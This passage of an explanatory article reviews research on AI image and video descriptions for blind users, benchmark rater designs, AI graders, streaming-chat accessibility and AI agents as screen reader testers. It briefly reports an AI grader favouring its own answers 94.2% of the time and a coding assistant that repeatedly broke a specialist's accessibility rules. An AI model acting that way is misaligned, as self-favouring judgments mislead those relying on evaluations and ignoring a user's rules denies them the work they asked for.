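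Harmful mistakes were reported by 61 of the blind and low-vision users (21%) and 29 of the 332 sighted ones (9%). One person asked for the directions on a tube of topical medication and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day." Another got wrong information about a tax form and avoided serious filing errors by checking with a human. The 21% is a share of users, so it doesn't measure how many descriptions are wrong. Blind users also had far more chances to encounter a harmful mistake, because they used the tools more often and for riskier tasks.

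The foundation's main report, *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), also covers benefits. At work, 32% of disabled participants used AI descriptions, compared with 13% of nondisabled participants, and students described converting course materials into formats their screen readers could read. Privacy can be another benefit. Hanuschock and Silverman found that 60% of description users would rather show a sensitive document to an AI tool than to a human reader if the tool didn't save or share the image. Only 17% of disabled users would if the tool shared the image with a technology company.

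Disabled users rated AI descriptions as more accurate than nondisabled users did, but rated AI captions as less accurate. Silverman and colleagues take this as a sign that disabled people detect caption errors more easily than description errors. This is plausible, but the caption ratings are weak evidence for it because only 54 of the 527 disabled caption users were deaf or hard of hearing. The survey also left out people who don't use AI, including any who stopped because of errors, and 72% of its participants had at least a bachelor's degree.

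*It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller survey with more detailed questions about errors. The respondents were 86 blind and low-vision Americans who used AI to identify products. They complained most often about accurate descriptions that left out something critical, such as a yogurt's flavor, and least often about completely invented descriptions. This order partly reflects which errors people can notice, because a missing flavor is obvious to someone who asked for it, while a wrong one may go undetected. One respondent's app identified canned pears as peaches, to which her husband was very allergic.

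More than half of the respondents said they rarely or never checked such descriptions with a sighted person, and over 45% said they would mostly rely on AI alone to read a medication label. But Hong and Kacorri (2024) found that many blind people compared the answer with its context, tried again or used a second app before asking for sighted help.

Chen, Iyer and Pavel automated the second-app method in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025). Their system queried three models three times each and summarized where the nine descriptions agreed and disagreed. With it, 15 blind and low-vision participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as with a single description. Such a test should also count the true claims that people reject, because someone who doubts everything will catch every error. The method can't expose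 a mistake that all the models share, and most models shared one about Arizona's deadline for fixing a ballot signature.

The choice of pictures affects accuracy too. Garg and colleagues tested four models on 1,859 product photos taken by blind people. The best, GPT-4.1, correctly identified the product in 98% of the clear photos but in only 75% of those that were blurred, rotated or badly framed. Most human labelers could still describe these poorer photos. Newer models may do better, but an auditor who tests only with clean stock photos will overestimate how well a tool works for the blind people who rely on it.

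### Blind raters, sighted raters and AI graders

Blind raters can judge whether an image description is clear and useful, but it usually takes a sighted rater to check its accuracy against the picture, and that rater may not know what a listener needs. Recent benchmarks therefore use both kinds of rater or adapt their questions to the raters they use.

In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) first asked six blind and low-vision people to rate whether descriptions of streets made them afraid and whether the descriptions were actionable, sufficient and concise. They preferred a short overview followed by details, with distances in meters or steps, to vague warnings about cars, but disagreed about how much detail to include.

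For the main dataset, 25 sighted annotators replaced the panel. Since they couldn't rate a blind person's fear, they checked for hazards and for made-up content. "Can I act on this?" became two questions about whether directions and distances were correct. The scores are useful, but they measure accuracy as judged by sighted people under rules that blind people helped to shape, so they shouldn't be reported as blind users' ratings.

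Benchmarks for video descriptions divide the work similarly. In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), eight sighted raters checked descriptions against the footage, while seven blind and low-vision participants judged whether the soundtrack and descriptions made sense without the footage. *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (2026) also relied on sighted experts to verify facts.

*VideoA11y* (2025) asked 40 blind and low-vision people to rate accuracy, and they chose its AI descriptions over those of novice human describers 90% of the time. This is good evidence of preference but weaker evidence of accuracy, because someone who can't see the footage can judge only whether a description fits the soundtrack. Chen and colleagues cite research in which blind users were more likely than sighted evaluators to find fluent but incorrect answers plausible.

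AI graders have different weaknesses. In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 12 types of fault in answers meant to help blind people, then asked seven models to name each fault's type. Each model could give two guesses, so random guessing would score about 17%. The best grader, GPT-5.4, scored 52.6%, and the best downloadable model scored 24.6%. Left-out evidence was among the hardest faults for GPT-5.4 to identify, which is worrying because missing information is what Garg and colleagues' respondents complained about most.

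GPT-5.4 also chose its own answer over the reference answer 94.2% of the time, whichever came first. Zhao and colleagues treat this as bias. Some of it may be, but the model's answer could sometimes be better than the reference. Separating bias from real differences in quality would take human judges who don't know which answer the model wrote. In the meantime, a model shouldn't grade its own descriptions.

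The researchers also built a grader that uses image-analysis tools, and had a model revise its answers using the grader's feedback. Two blind or low-vision people preferred these answers in 67.5% of 40 comparisons, and preferred answers revised with ordinary feedback in 17.5%. They rated clarity, helpfulness and apparent safety without checking the facts, so the preferred answers may not have been more accurate.

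The cheapest reliable way to test the alt text for the office's chart is to have a sighted person check it against the spreadsheet and a blind reader say whether it answers their question.

### Running a task test

Technical rules miss many of the problems people have. A study cited in *TaskAudit* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that users encountered 36 types of accessibility problem, but WCAG 2.1 covered only 22 of them. In a task test, testers look for the rest by watching disabled people try to do something they would want to do.

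1. Write tasks as goals, without naming buttons or headings. For example, "Find out when registration closes", "Find how many jobs one employer offers" and "Register for the fair".
2. Recruit people who use the relevant assistive technology, both beginners and experts, and pay them. People who use magnification, voice control or switches need tests of their own.
3. Let participants use their own devices and settings, and record the screen reader, browser and versions.
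4. Record whether each person finished alone, finished with help, gave up, or wrongly believed they had finished.
5. Time the tasks, and save most questions for afterward, because talking while a screen reader is speaking slows people down.
6. Plant a false description in some of the files, and record who notices, how, and how sure everyone is of the answer.

A completion rate alone would not reveal which participants left with the wrong date without realizing it. To test whether people notice mistakes, the auditor could plant an error, such as the 450 in the chart's alt text. The report should include the 74% increase so that participants have a fair chance to detect the error. Some participants should get a correct version, to show how often people doubt true figures. The auditor should warn everyone beforehand that some information may be wrong, and correct any errors before they leave.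 Planted errors should never involve anything a participant might act on, such as their own medication.

Small tests are good at finding common barriers. If a barrier affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants meets it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Share of users affected | Chance of seeing it with 5 people | Chance of seeing it with 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% |
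| 20% | 67% | 89% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% |

The formula applies only if participants resemble the wider group of users, and ten volunteers from one mailing list may not. One person is still enough to prove that a barrier exists. If a participant can't find the "Register" button because it has no name in the code, the auditor can confirm the fault without recruiting anyone else.

A test with five or ten people can't measure a success rate precisely. If eight of ten complete the registration, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 49% to 94%. If all ten succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, and if all five of five succeed, it could be as high as 45%. If ten participants each do six tasks, the 60 results are not independent trials. A vendor who advertises "100% task success with blind users" should therefore say how many users took part.

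### Hearing a chat answer as it arrives

The tasks should include using the chatbot itself. Chat products usually display an answer a few words at a time. Sighted users can start reading immediately, but a screen reader doesn't normally announce text that appears away from the user's current position. The developer has to mark that part of the page as a live region so that the screen reader announces changes there.

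Without a live region, a blind user may hear nothing after sending a question and have to keep searching the page for an answer. If the product adds each fragment of the answer to a live region as it arrives, the user may hear "Registr", "ation closes on" and "May 4" as separate announcements. Some settings make the screen reader repeat the whole region after every change, so the user hears the answer from the beginning each time text is added.

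One solution is to keep the moving text out of the live region and add only finished sentences to it:

```html
<div role="status">Writing an answer</div>

<div role="log">
  <p>Registration closes on May 4.</p>
</div>
```

The first element announces that the system is working. The second is a log, a live region where the screen reader should normally announce only new content. Announcing the answer only once it is complete would make the speech smoother but could leave the user in silence for half a minute. The finished answer also has to stay on the page with real headings, lists and tables, because an announcement plays once and the user can't navigate within it.

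Screen readers and browsers handle live regions differently, so an auditor should test several combinations of the two, using a short answer, a long answer with a table, and an error message. The useful measurements are the time until the first meaningful speech, any words lost or repeated, and whether the user can stop the answer and read it again. These tests matter beyond the technology industry, since Bailey (2026), in *Making Immersive LLM Chat Experiences More Accessible*, lists the US government's America.gov as a full-screen chat site, along with ChatGPT and Claude.

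### AI agents as screen reader testers

Recruiting people takes time, so some developers want AI agents to operate the screen reader instead and look for barriers that appear only during use, such as a menu that opens without the screen reader announcing it. Automated checkers mostly miss these barriers.

Zhong and colleagues built TaskAudit to find such barriers in phone apps. One part lists tasks based on a screenshot, a second attempts them using only the screen reader's output, and a third checks the record of those attempts for faults. On 54 screens, TaskAudit found 48 of 78 known errors of this kind, while existing checkers found between 4 and 20. In one app, it found so many airplane symbols in the reading order that a screen reader user could hardly reach the main menu.

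However, an agent's failure doesn't prove that there is a barrier. TaskAudit's agents completed 96% of their tasks when there were no accessibility errors. If real barriers affected 5% of the tasks in an app and an agent failed at all of them, it would also fail at about 4% of the others. More than 40% of its failures would then not be caused by barriers. *ScreenAudit* (2025), in which a language model reads screen reader transcripts, had a similar problem. Its GPT-4o version found 69% of the errors, but about 28% of the errors it reported weren't real.

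Steenhout, the specialist whose coding assistant kept breaking his accessibility rules, argues that an AI agent's success with a screen reader shouldn't count as a pass, because it shows only that one agent completed one route with one setup (*AI can operate a screen reader. What does that actually test?*, Steenhout, 2026). The agent knows the goal from the start and may be able to read the page's code directly. A person has to discover the controls, remember where they are while the speech continues, and recover from wrong turns. Screen reader users also differ in how they navigate. In a 2026 WebAIM survey that he cites, 72.1% of advanced users said they would first use headings to find information on a long page, compared with 41.4% of beginners.

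Better design can answer some of these objections. TaskAudit's agents work without seeing the screen, and repeating each test would show how much their routes vary. Steenhout's point about effort is harder to answer, because an agent can move through 200 items to complete a task that most people would abandon. Counting the steps would help, though it wouldn't capture confusing speech or fatigue. Steenhout offers accessibility training, so he has an interest in keeping experts involved, but TaskAudit's developers also expect people to review its reports.

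He accepts using agents to find things worth investigating, as long as nobody uses their results alone to claim that a product is accessible. The office could first run a checker and an agent on its registration form and fix the faults they find. The disabled people it pays to test the form could then spend their time on problems the software missed.
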